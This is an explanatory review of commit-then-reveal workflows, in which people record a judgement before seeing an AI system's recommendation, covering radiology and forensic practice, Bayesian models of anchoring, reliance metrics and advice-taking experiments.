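# Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation: two-stage decision workflows and the evidence on them

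## How a commit-then-reveal workflow is built

In a commit-then-reveal workflow, a person records a judgement on a case before seeing an AI system's recommendation, then may revise that judgement and makes the final decision. Developers have built AI advisers for doctors, lenders and judges, among others, and whoever installs one must decide when to show its advice. Showing it from the start may settle the person's answer before they have examined the case. If the advice is delayed, the person has to do the work unaided first and may grow attached to a mistake before seeing it.

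*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete commit-then-reveal workflow for reading dog X-rays. Veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, checked each image for 33 possible findings. For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to the likelihood that it was present, chose yes or no, and noted whether she would want a colleague's second opinion. The interface hid an AI tool's scores for the same findings until she had finished and clicked a button. It then showed the tool's likelihood for each finding, with a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. She could change her answers before going on to the next dog, but could not return to an earlier one.

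The radiologist's answers before she clicks to see the AI's scores are her first judgement, and her answers when she leaves the image are her final judgement. Fogliato and colleagues call this the two-step workflow. Other radiologists in the study worked in one step, with the scores shown beside the X-ray from the beginning, an arrangement known as concurrent display. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls the two-step workflow human-first and the one-step workflow AI-first.

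### What the order is meant to prevent

The main reason for holding the scores back is anchoring, in which an early value or answer pulls a later judgement further than its information justifies. Suppose the tool scores an enlarged heart at 80% on an image where the radiologist, working alone, would have said 30%. If she answers 60%, part of that move may be sensible, since a good tool's score is evidence. Anchoring is the part that would remain if she learned that the score was for a different dog.

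Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence. A radiologist shows it when she measures the heart and finds it normal, but still enters "present" because of the software's red triangle.

Both of these are tendencies in a person's thinking, whereas overreliance and underreliance are outcomes that a researcher can count. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something that tasted similar. A participant who followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient was overrelying on it. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a radiologist overlooks a fracture, the software marks it, and she keeps her answer of "absent". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats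 underreliance as a weakness of the whole advisory arrangement, because people who disagree with correct AI advice do not adopt it often enough.

These errors are hard to count case by case when the scores are on screen from the start. If the tool and the radiologist both wrongly call a finding present, nobody can tell whether she followed the tool or made the same error by herself. A judgement recorded before she sees the scores shows which happened. The workflow therefore lets an organisation measure overreliance among its staff as well as guard against it, whereas concurrent display leaves no such record to check.

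Committing first replaces one anchor, the AI's recommendation, with another, the person's own answer. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, object that the person's analysis and the system's run separately, and the person has to make sense of the AI's output afterwards, reasoning backwards from a conclusion they had no part in reaching. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a commit step for accountants who consult a language model, but leaves open whether the step reduces harmful reliance or reinforces an incorrect initial answer. Much of the experimental work on these workflows bears on whether anchoring on one's own answer does more damage than anchoring on the AI's.

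### The steps, and the choices inside them

The reader has to see the case without the AI's opinion, which can leak through the display. The Mars platform had to hide the tool's output in two places because the red triangles appeared both beside the findings and in the navigation bar. The opinion can also leak outside the reading screen. Radiology departments also use AI to put urgent scans at the top of the work list. A radiologist who knows her list is sorted this way has learned something about a scan before she opens it, even if the reading software hides the AI's output.

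Next the system asks for the person's first judgement, and the form of the question determines what can be learned from the answer. A yes or no is quick to give and makes disagreement with the AI unambiguous. An analyst can then compute the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, separately for right and wrong advice. But a radiologist who thinks a finding is 45% likely and one who thinks it is 5% likely may both enter "no", even though the first would need to change their estimate much less to switch to "yes".

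A probability captures smaller changes in judgement than a yes-or-no call does. If the first judgement is 30%, the tool's score 80% and the final judgement 50%, the person has moved 20 points out of a possible 50, a weight of advice of 0.4. But a probability doesn't show what the person would decide, because a 40% suspicion might lead to further tests in one clinic and to none in another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews radiology detection software before it goes on sale, describes a way to record both in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for companies testing such software. The reader makes a yes-or-no call and immediately afterwards gives a rating consistent with it. The FDA wants companies to calculate sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the reader calls positive) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the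 reader calls negative) from an explicit clinical decision, such as whether to recall the patient, instead of inferring them from ratings.

In the more demanding accounting protocol, the accountant must enter a conclusion, the key evidence considered, and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the language model's panel opens. Writing down evidence takes longer than clicking, but it lets a later reviewer see whether the accountant revised the conclusion because of a missed fact or simply deferred to the model, which a number alone would not show. It could also make people less willing to change their minds, since a written argument is probably harder to abandon than a slider setting.

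Default values strongly affect what gets recorded. On the Mars platform, every slider started at 0% and every answer at "no". This saved the radiologists many clicks, because only about 7% of the findings in the image set were present (91 out of 1,320). But every untouched row was also recorded as a confident "absent", so the record doesn't show whether a radiologist looked for a fracture and found none, or never looked.

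Once the person has entered an answer, the system can either lock it or log a copy and let the person keep editing. The radiologists at Mars could edit their answers after the click, and the researchers could compare the two versions because the platform had registered the provisional ones. Allowing edits without a log is a poor design, because the revision overwrites the first judgement and nobody can then tell whether the AI changed anything.

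Some designs restrict which changes a person may make. The FDA tells companies to justify the clinical relevance of any special rules for changing the unaided reading. For example, a rule might let a radiologist add findings after seeing the software's marks but not withdraw any. This stops her from dropping a tumour she spotted herself because the software didn't mark it, but it also stops her from withdrawing false alarms, so the number of findings can't fall.

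*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a similar lock in a workflow for AI-assisted social science, where researchers pass through decision gates before they can see the estimates that depend on their decisions. The paper compares the gates to pre-commitment devices because each decision is based on information available before the result. It also acknowledges that nobody observed how long the researchers spent at each gate or what they attended to. Any commit step has the same gap, since software can require users to commit before the reveal but can't control how much they think before committing.

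In the simplest version, the system shows the recommendation for every case after the person commits, as it did at Mars once the radiologist had clicked. A designer could instead let people choose whether to ask for the recommendation after committing, which saves time on easy cases. But people who are sure of themselves have little reason to ask, even when they are wrong and a second view might catch the error.

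Conditional reveal shows the AI's recommendation only if it differs from the person's first judgement. On a yes-or-no question, someone who knows this rule can still infer the AI's answer when nothing appears, because a blank screen means the AI agreed. In those cases the person saves time but doesn't see the AI's confidence score or explanation. For probabilities, the designer also has to choose how large a difference counts as disagreement, since 30% and 35% differ without amounting to one. Conditional reveal may also make people resist the advice, because all the advice they see contradicts their first judgement. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unsolicited advice of this kind can provoke reactance, a resistance to the advice as such.

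In another variant, people commit to their own answer first only on some cases. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a mathematical model with no human participants, considers a free warning flag that tends to go up on cases in the AI's blind spots. The person works independently only on the flagged cases, whereas the ordinary workflow requires independent work on every case before anyone knows whether it is needed. If the flag misses a case in a blind spot, no one examines that case independently.

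After the reveal, someone has to settle any disagreement. Usually it is the same person, who has already committed to one of the two answers. A third party who hasn't committed to either can settle it instead. *Beyond AI advice* proposes a design in which a human and an AI system decide independently, and a tiebreaker chooses when they differ. The argument for this design is that ordinary advice leaves the person receiving it solely responsible for telling good recommendations from bad ones. The drawback is that every disputed case takes another person's time.

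The last step is to record the final judgement. To reconstruct what happened, a reviewer also needs the first judgement and the recommendation as it appeared on the screen at the time. That recommendation is easy to lose. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, note that some decision-support systems change their recommendations as new patient data come in. They call for meticulous logs that tie each AI output to a date and time, and favour records that also identify the version of the algorithm.

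### Arrangements that resemble it

Several other designs also try to keep people from substituting the AI's answer for their own thinking. They differ from commit-then-reveal in when they show the answer and what they record.

| Arrangement | When the person sees the AI's answer | First judgement on record | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-then-reveal | After committing | Yes | The same person |
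| Conditional reveal | After committing, if the answers differ | Yes | The same person |
| Commitment on flagged cases | After committing if there is a flag, otherwise at once | On flagged cases only | The same person |
| Concurrent display | Together with the case | No | The same person |
| Enforced delay | After a fixed wait | No | The same person |
| Advice on request | Whenever they ask | No | The same person |
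| Independent readings | Not before their decision is final | Yes | A tiebreaker |

Buçinca and colleagues compared three designs in their meal task. In the "update" condition, which is commit-then-reveal, people chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and could change their choice. In the "wait" condition, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. In the "on demand" condition, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked for it. All three are forms of cognitive forcing, which means adding steps at the moment of decision that interrupt quick, habitual judgement and make a person think. The idea comes from clinical medicine, where the steps include checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

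An enforced delay gives people time to form a view but doesn't require one. Some people will use the 30 seconds to study the plate and some won't, and the data from the two groups will look alike. Showing the advice only on request is closer to making people commit first. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, class it as a variation on the sequential design because both encourage an initial judgement. But it doesn't require that judgement, so a person can press the button as soon as the case opens and see the advice before forming a view, as in a concurrent display.

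With two independent readings, unlike in commit-then-reveal, the first reader cannot revise their answer after seeing the AI's. This completely protects the first reader's judgement from the AI's influence. It also prevents that reader from learning from the AI's answer, so the workflow relies on the tiebreaker to make use of it.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an approach called evaluative AI, in which the system gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the person is considering but does not recommend one. Its supporters present it as an alternative to both human-first and AI-first designs. It has no single moment of reveal, so the question of which evidence to show largely replaces the question of timing.

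### Where the practice came from

Radiology had commit-then-reveal software well before the current generation of AI. Computer-aided detection programs, which mark places on a scan that may be abnormal, have been available for decades, and an FDA advisory panel discussed how to test them in 2008 and 2009. Radiologists distinguish three ways of using such a program, described in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* (Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues, 2024). When the program is a second reader, the radiologist reads the images unaided, then rereads them with the program's results. When it is a concurrent reader, the results are available throughout. When it is a first reader, it analyses the images before the radiologist does, and the radiologist reviews only the candidates it picked out. First-reader mode could save the most time but needs the most reliable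 software, because the radiologist may never see a lesion that the program misses. Gleeson and colleagues wrote in February 2023 that most commercial algorithms had been validated as second or concurrent readers and that no system was yet licensed to act as a first reader in clinical work.

The second-reader design is also convenient to test, because each radiologist reads the same scan first without the AI and then with it in one sitting. To evaluate a concurrent reader, a company has to bring its radiologists back for a separate session, and the FDA recommends waiting at least four weeks so that they do not remember the cases.

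In daily practice, the order depends on people keeping to it. Gleeson and colleagues worry that young radiologists on call might turn on second-reader software at the outset and base their reports on its results. They call this off-label use, by analogy with prescribing a drug for a purpose regulators have not approved. A trainee who works that way also misses the practice she would need to challenge the software later.

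Psychologists use the same sequence, mainly to measure how far advice moves people's estimates. In a judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) makes an estimate, hears advice from another, and then gives a final estimate. Researchers repeatedly find that people discount the advice, which Steyvers and Kumar attribute to judges having no access to their advisors' reasoning. They treat AI-assisted decisions as a form of advice taking, so results that predate the AI systems are still relevant to designing for them.

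Forensic science adopted the rule after errors such as the FBI's in 2004, when it wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the error involved circular reasoning. An examiner who has studied a suspect's print can go back to the smudged trace and find in it the features he now expects. The remedy is linear sequential unmasking, in which examiners analyse and document the trace from the crime scene before they see the suspect's sample. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an article on bias in forensic and legal work, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach at least partly in response to those findings.

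A forensic examiner eventually has to compare the suspect's fingerprint with the trace, because the fingerprint is evidence. An AI recommendation, by contrast, is usually an opinion about material the person already has, so they can decide without it.

A later version of the method, linear sequential unmasking-expanded, covers forensic decisions in general and gives criteria for ordering information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant to the task. A handwriting expert forms an opinion of the letter shapes in the questioned document before seeing any of the suspect's writing, and a pathologist examines the body before anything else. By these criteria, an AI recommendation would come late in the sequence because it is already a conclusion about the case.

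## What theory predicts about the order of judgement and advice

For an ideal reasoner, it makes no difference whether the AI's recommendation comes before or after the first judgement. This reasoner follows Bayes' rule, a formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. In the rule's simplest form, the reasoner starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The ratio is 6 if the evidence is six times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false.

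Suppose one in five dogs sent for an X-ray has an enlarged heart, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI tool flags the image, and flags are six times as likely for enlarged hearts as for normal ones. The heart looks normal to the radiologist, which is three times as likely if it is normal as if it is enlarged. If she looks first, her odds of enlargement fall from 1/4 to 1/12 (about 8%), and the flag then raises them to 1/2 (33%). If she sees the flag first, her odds rise to 3/2 (60%), then fall to 1/2 when she looks. She ends at 33% either way. Her impression and the flag might share errors, for instance if the image is blurred. An ideal reasoner allows for this by adjusting the likelihood ratio of whichever comes second, and the final odds are still the same in either order.

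*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this property path independence and contrasts it with two common human errors, giving too much weight to early evidence (primacy) or to late evidence (recency). In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) show that the benefit of AI assistance equals the value of the information it adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for using that information badly. For an ideal reasoner, this penalty is zero, so seeing the AI's output can't make her decisions worse on average. The order can therefore matter for real people only by changing how well they use the advice or how much they find out about the case.

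### Why judging first might help

The X-ray example assumes that the radiologist looks equally carefully in both orders. But looking takes effort, and even a perfectly rational person may do less of it once she has seen an answer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models someone who receives AI advice and then decides how much to investigate. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 60% chance that treatment would do harm (a payoff of −3), a 30% chance that it would help a little (+1) and a 10% chance that the condition is severe and treatment would help a lot (+3). Without AI, she investigates before deciding, and her decisions have an average payoff of 0.364.

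Now she gets an AI tool that identifies every severe case perfectly. She treats those patients but neither investigates nor treats the rest, because finding the ones who would benefit a little isn't worth the effort to her. Her decisions are now worth 0.300, which is 17.6% less than before, because the patients who would have benefited a little go untreated. The doctor is still better off, since she no longer puts in the effort of investigating, which was equivalent to 0.244.

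Chen and colleagues compare advice with no advice and don't model a workflow in which the doctor commits to a judgement first. If she investigated as though she were alone and only then saw the AI's answer, she would keep the value of her investigation and could only gain from the advice. This is probably the best theoretical argument for committing first. But a doctor who knows the answer is coming still has a reason to investigate less, and she may enter a careless first judgement just to see the answer.

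The argument is also weaker for yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible states, such as a fracture being present or absent, advice never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average than having no AI. Any net harm in these cases must therefore come from mistakes in weighing the evidence rather than from rational effort-saving.

People may also fail to examine a case out of habit, not because they have weighed the effort. Jessica Hullman (2022), a computer scientist writing on the *Statistical Modeling* blog, argues that if interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, researchers were wrong to assume that they had been deliberating. A comment under her post suggests using the effect of a simple interruption as a baseline, to see whether more elaborate designs do more than get people to pay attention. By that standard, a commit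 step should improve decisions more than a simple pause does.

The other argument for committing first is that it keeps the person's errors independent of the AI's. Suppose a person and an AI system each make an unbiased estimate of a quantity, with an error variance of 1. If their errors have correlation r, the average of the two estimates has variance (1 + r)/2. With independent errors, the variance is 0.5, half that of either estimate alone. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.75, so half of that reduction is lost. If the person copies the AI, the correlation is 1 and the average is no better than either estimate alone.

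Independence matters even more for rare conditions. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient and the other's judgement is unknown, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1%. If the doctor flagged the patient only because she saw the AI's flag, hers adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%.

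Committing first doesn't make a person's judgement fully independent of the AI's recommendation, because both are often based on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues measure this by the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. People tend to treat overlapping evidence as separate confirmation, an error called correlation neglect. For example, a radiologist who is fairly sure of a fracture may become very sure when the software agrees, even though both conclusions rest on the same faint line.

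Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this double-counting does harm. If a person ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully, a more capable AI can make her decisions less accurate once she holds more than half of its evidence. Distrust raises that threshold. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers answering multiple-choice questions with help from two language models released in 2024 gave the AI's information 28.5% of the weight an ideal reasoner would. At that level of trust, a more capable AI can reduce accuracy only if the overlap exceeds about 86%. So underweighting the AI can partly make up for double-counting, and training people to trust it more could make their decisions worse where the overlap is high.

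### Why a first answer might get in the way

Committing first could lead people to give their own answer too much weight. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, provide a way to express this. They modify Bayes' rule by raising each factor to a power:

final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (ratio for the case)^α × (ratio for the AI's output)^β

When all three powers equal 1, the model describes an ideal reasoner. Rastogi and colleagues represent anchoring on the AI as β above 1, and confirmation bias, in which people cling to what they already believed, as γ above 1. In the X-ray example, a β of 2 squares the flag's weight, from 6 to 36. The radiologist's final odds become 3 to 1, so she reports an enlarged heart with 75% confidence when the evidence supports only 33%.

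Rastogi and colleagues' participants saw the AI's prediction together with the case, but the model can be extended to people who commit first by using their first judgement as the prior. Suppose the radiologist has looked at another image and put the chance of an enlarged heart at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A flag with a ratio of 6 should raise her odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and change her answer. If γ is 2, her first judgement counts twice, so she reaches only 40% and keeps her answer of "absent". The commit step is meant to prevent the error in the first example, but it risks causing this one.

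Psychologists often explain anchoring by saying that people adjust from a starting value and, because adjusting takes effort, stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Someone who has just finished a case already has a plausible answer, and taking the advice seriously means reopening the case. Confidence may make them even less willing to revise it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models the chance that an expert accepts contradictory advice as depending on the AI's stated confidence and the expert's confidence in the original decision. If examining a case makes people more confident even when they are wrong, they will reject more good advice after committing, on top of the discount they already apply to other people's advice.

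As an alternative, Holmberg and colleagues suggest leaving more of the analysis to the person. One system they discuss asks questions to prompt reflection during the analysis, without making recommendations.

Recency would have the opposite effect. In a commit-then-reveal workflow, the AI's recommendation is the last thing the person sees before the final judgement. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites a study in which people judging a sequence of evidence often gave the most weight to the latest outcome. If that carries over, withholding the recommendation until after the first judgement would increase its influence. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether the delay makes the recommendation more or less influential.

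### Is following good advice anchoring?

Testing whether committing first reduces anchoring on the AI requires a way to measure anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, with the AI's prediction on screen. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match, although it was right on only 66.5% of the test data. In the main task, the workers saw 36 predictions, eight of which the researchers had changed from right to wrong. On those eight, people disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that more time helped people move away from the anchor.

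Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that these workers were behaving sensibly. The researchers had told them that the AI was right 85% of the time, and their training confirmed this. Following such an adviser sometimes produces a wrong answer, but that doesn't make it a bias. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, psychologists spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. Any influence the wheel had was an error because the wheel, unlike most AI recommendations, carried no information.

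Rastogi and colleagues' own model shows how serious this objection is. A prediction from an AI with 85% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or 5.7, compared with only 2.0 at 66.5% accuracy. A worker who believed the researchers' figure of 85% and reasoned perfectly would therefore give the same answers as one who knew the true accuracy and had a β of about 2.5, so we can't use the agreement rate to distinguish deception from bias. The effect of extra time is ambiguous too, because someone who has had only ten seconds knows less about the student and has good reason to rely on the AI.

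In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, with 479 workers, the AI was right about 60% of the time and unaided people 61.9%. In the four groups that saw the AI's predictions, average accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 61.9%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than unaided people, which Rastogi and colleagues attribute to anchoring. Collins points out that they also did markedly better when it was right, and that any design that made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often. He thinks the usual problem is too little anchoring, because people so often do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone.

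Collins is right that agreement alone is no evidence of bias, but that doesn't show that people give AI advice the weight it deserves. To test this, a researcher has to know how good the advice was and how good the person's judgement would have been without it. The researcher can learn the second by recording the person's judgement before showing them the advice.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

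weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Someone who first estimates 100, receives advice of 140 and then settles on 112 has moved 12 of the 40 units towards the advice, which gives a score of 0.3. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because there is no distance to move. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the measure with absolute distances and prints the fraction upside down. Even with the fraction corrected, someone who moved away from the advice, from 100 to 88, would also score 0.3.

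A weight of advice shows bias only if it differs from the best weight for the task. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, reports a mean weight of advice of 0.51 and interprets it as moderate anchoring on the AI. But if the person's errors and the AI's are equally large, a weight of 0.5 minimises the error of the final estimate. If the errors are independent and the AI's have a quarter of the variance of the person's, the best weight is 0.8, and someone at 0.51 is using the AI too little.

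### From switch rates to accuracy

On a task with two possible answers, a person who disagrees with the AI can only switch to its answer or keep their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) divides these disagreements into four outcomes: the person rightly switches, wrongly switches, rightly stays or wrongly stays. Cases where the person's first judgement matches the AI's recommendation provide no information about reliance.

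Two switch rates summarise these outcomes, s₁ for right advice and s₀ for wrong advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports the same information as relative AI reliance, which equals s₁, and relative self-reliance, which equals 1 − s₀. Some measures, such as overreliance as defined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, divide by all disagreements instead, so a person's score can change with the AI's accuracy even if their behaviour doesn't.

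Final accuracy follows from the switch rates and three other quantities. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c₁ the accuracy of the person's first judgement on cases where the AI is right, and c₀ its accuracy where the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, the person ends up right by starting right, or by starting wrong and switching, which together give c₁ + (1 − c₁)s₁. When the AI is wrong, a person who starts wrong has given the same answer as the AI and sees no reason to change it. The only way to end up right is to start right and stay, which gives c₀(1 − s₀). Weighting the two situations by how often they occur gives:

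final accuracy = a[c₁ + (1 − c₁)s₁] + (1 − a)c₀(1 − s₀)

This assumes that nobody abandons an answer the AI agrees with. Rastogi and colleagues use a more general version that needs only how often people agree with right advice and with wrong advice, so it also covers concurrent display.

Suppose two people's first judgements are 80% accurate whether or not the AI is right, so that c₁ = c₀ = 0.8. The receptive person switches to right advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time. The sceptical person switches to right advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 5% of the time. If the AI is 90% accurate, the receptive person's final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.64, or 89.2%, and the sceptical person's is 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.76, or 85.0%.

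| AI alone | Receptive person | Sceptical person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80.8% | 82.0% |
| 80% | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| 95% | 90.6% | 85.5% |

The sceptic does 6 points worse when the AI is right (0.86 against 0.92) and 12 points better when it is wrong (0.76 against 0.64). The two do equally well overall if the AI is right two thirds of the time, and the sceptic does better if it is right less often. So a design that makes people more sceptical can improve decisions with a poor AI and harm them with a good one, even though it changes behaviour in exactly the same way.

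Both people beat their own unaided 80% in every row, but neither beats a 90% accurate AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) notes that the accuracy of people who always follow the AI is simply the AI's accuracy, and the formula agrees: with s₁ = s₀ = 1 it reduces to a. To do better than that, the person has to overrule the AI at the right times. Setting final accuracy above a and rearranging gives:

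(1 − a)c₀(1 − s₀) > a(1 − c₁)(1 − s₁)

The left side of the condition covers cases in which the person was correct and held out against wrong advice, and the right side covers cases in which the person was wrong and held out against correct advice. If the person is 80% accurate and the AI 90%, the person must hold out against wrong advice more than 2.25 times as often as against correct advice to meet the condition. The receptive person holds out against wrong advice 80% of the time and correct advice 40% of the time, a ratio of 2. The sceptic's rates are 95% and 70%, a ratio of about 1.4, so neither person meets the condition. If the AI is 95% accurate, the required ratio rises to 4.75.

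People can meet this condition only if they can tell which disagreements to concede. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives the best policy for a worker who knows how likely she is to be right on each case, which is to switch to the AI's answer only when her chance is lower than the AI's. Switching more or less often lowers her accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives a similar rule for an AI that reports its confidence, under which the person should keep their own answer unless the AI is confident enough to be the more accurate of the two.

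Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two ways people can fall short of the ideal when deciding whether to switch to an AI's recommendation. Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from switching on the wrong cases, even at about the right rate. If committing to an answer first made people switch less across the board, it would reduce reliance loss only for those who had been switching too much. It would reduce discrimination loss only if examining the case first helped people recognise bad advice.

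Independence matters in this formula too, through the gap between c₁ and c₀. Suppose a person is still right 80% of the time overall, but tends to make the same mistakes as a 90% accurate AI, so that c₀ is only 0.4 and c₁ is about 0.84. With the receptive person's switch rates, final accuracy falls from 89.2% to 87.6%, because the person corrects fewer of the AI's errors.

We can also use the formula to estimate how much accuracy could be lost by committing first. Suppose the commit step turns a receptive person into a sceptical one, and the AI is 90% accurate. If the person's own judgement doesn't improve, final accuracy drops by 4.2 points. To offset that loss, the extra care over the first judgement would have to raise its accuracy from 80% to about 86%.

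## Experiments on advice from other people

Psychologists measured how people use advice long before AI systems gave advice. In a judge-advisor experiment, the person deciding often never meets the adviser and sees only a number that an earlier participant entered. Researchers usually trace the design to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). Their paper, *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, compared people who answered before the advice arrived with people who saw the advice first. Most later studies dropped that comparison. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the standard procedure, in which everyone answers first because researchers need that answer to calculate the weight of advice. These studies show how much people discount advice, but not whether answering first causes them to discount it.

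### How much weight people give a peer

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one drawn at random from 50 that other people had given earlier, and gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for every final estimate with a smaller error than average. The advisers were slightly more accurate, with an average error of about 50 years compared with the students' 56, so a weight of around a half would have been reasonable. The students gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, which means giving another person's opinion less weight than one's own when it deserves about as much.

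Discounting the advice made the students' answers only slightly less accurate. Advice reduced their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, or about 20%. Yaniv used the true dates to work out that the best weight would have averaged 0.44, which was 0.17 more than the students gave the advice. Adding 0.17 to the weight in every answer would have reduced the errors by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. A simple model may explain why. If two people's errors are independent and each has a variance of 1, a final estimate that gives the advice weight w has a variance of (1 − w)² + w². Ignoring the advice leaves the variance at 1, and the ideal weight of 0.5 halves it. The students' average weight of 0.27 reduces it to 0.61, nearly four fifths of the possible reduction.

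Feedback doesn't seem to remove the discount. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) describe three experiments on how people weight advice and a fourth on what they would pay for it. In the first, participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could track how well they and their advisers were doing. Yaniv reports that the results were similar to his own, which he obtained without giving feedback. People gave good advisers more weight than poor ones but discounted both. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

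Some people also give less weight to advice that is further from their own answer. In Yaniv's second experiment, with 48 students, the more accurate half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice near their first estimate, 0.27 to advice at a moderate distance and 0.17 to distant advice. The less accurate half gave about 0.5 to all three. For someone who knows the subject, a distant answer is more likely to be wrong, so some of this discounting is sensible. But it also makes more knowledgeable people harder to correct when they have made a large mistake.

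*Seeking advice* reports three experiments that found the opposite pattern. People could look at as many other estimates as they liked before revising their own. When the first piece of advice was far from their own answer, they looked at more estimates, and they gave distant advice more weight than close advice. People may be readier to accept a surprising answer if they can check it against others.

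### Does having an opinion first do harm?

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, argue that people use advice best when they have no opinion of their own. They asked students how many calories various foods contain. In their first experiment, one group answered, saw five other people's estimates and then gave a final answer. A second group, whom the researchers call blindfolded, saw six estimates with a letter in place of the food's name, so they had to rely on the estimates alone.

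In the second experiment, nobody recorded a first answer, and the group that knew the food saw its name and six estimates together. In the third, the blindfolded group gave an estimate, then learned what the food was and could revise that estimate.

| Experiment | Students | What the group that knew the food did | Its average error (calories) | Blindfolded group's average error (calories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
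| 1 | 67 | Answered, then saw five estimates | 76.2 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 89 | Saw six estimates with the question | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| 3 | 92 | Saw five estimates with the question | 78.2 | 63.9, then 66.2 once they knew the food |

The blindfolded students were more accurate in every experiment. In the first, the students who knew the food kept their initial answer in 52.5% of cases. Their final error was 76.2, about the same as if they had averaged two randomly chosen estimates (74.1), although they had six, including their own. Averaging all six would have reduced the error to 55.2. Discounting advice adds much more error with several advisers than with one, because people give the whole group about as much weight as they would give a single adviser.

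The blindfolding result doesn't show that committing first is harmful, because blindfolded people don't know the question at all. Testing the commit step requires comparing people who all know the question, only some of whom answer before seeing the advice. The first two experiments allow a rough comparison. Students who committed first had an average error of 76.2, and those who saw everything at once had an average error of 76.0. The groups came from separate experiments, and the second saw one more outside estimate, so the comparison could miss a small effect. Still, there is no sign that recording an answer made people use advice worse.

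The third experiment is harder to dismiss, because the blindfolded students eventually learned the name of the food. They then changed their answers in about 80% of cases, and were still about 12 calories more accurate than students who saw the food and the estimates together. So it can help to consider the advice before the case. But these students knew no more about calories than their advisers did, and they had five opinions to combine. Someone with a single adviser and no view of the case can only copy the advice. For example, a radiologist who saw the AI's score but not the scan could only repeat the score. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that suspending judgement may matter less when the person deciding is more expert than the advisers.

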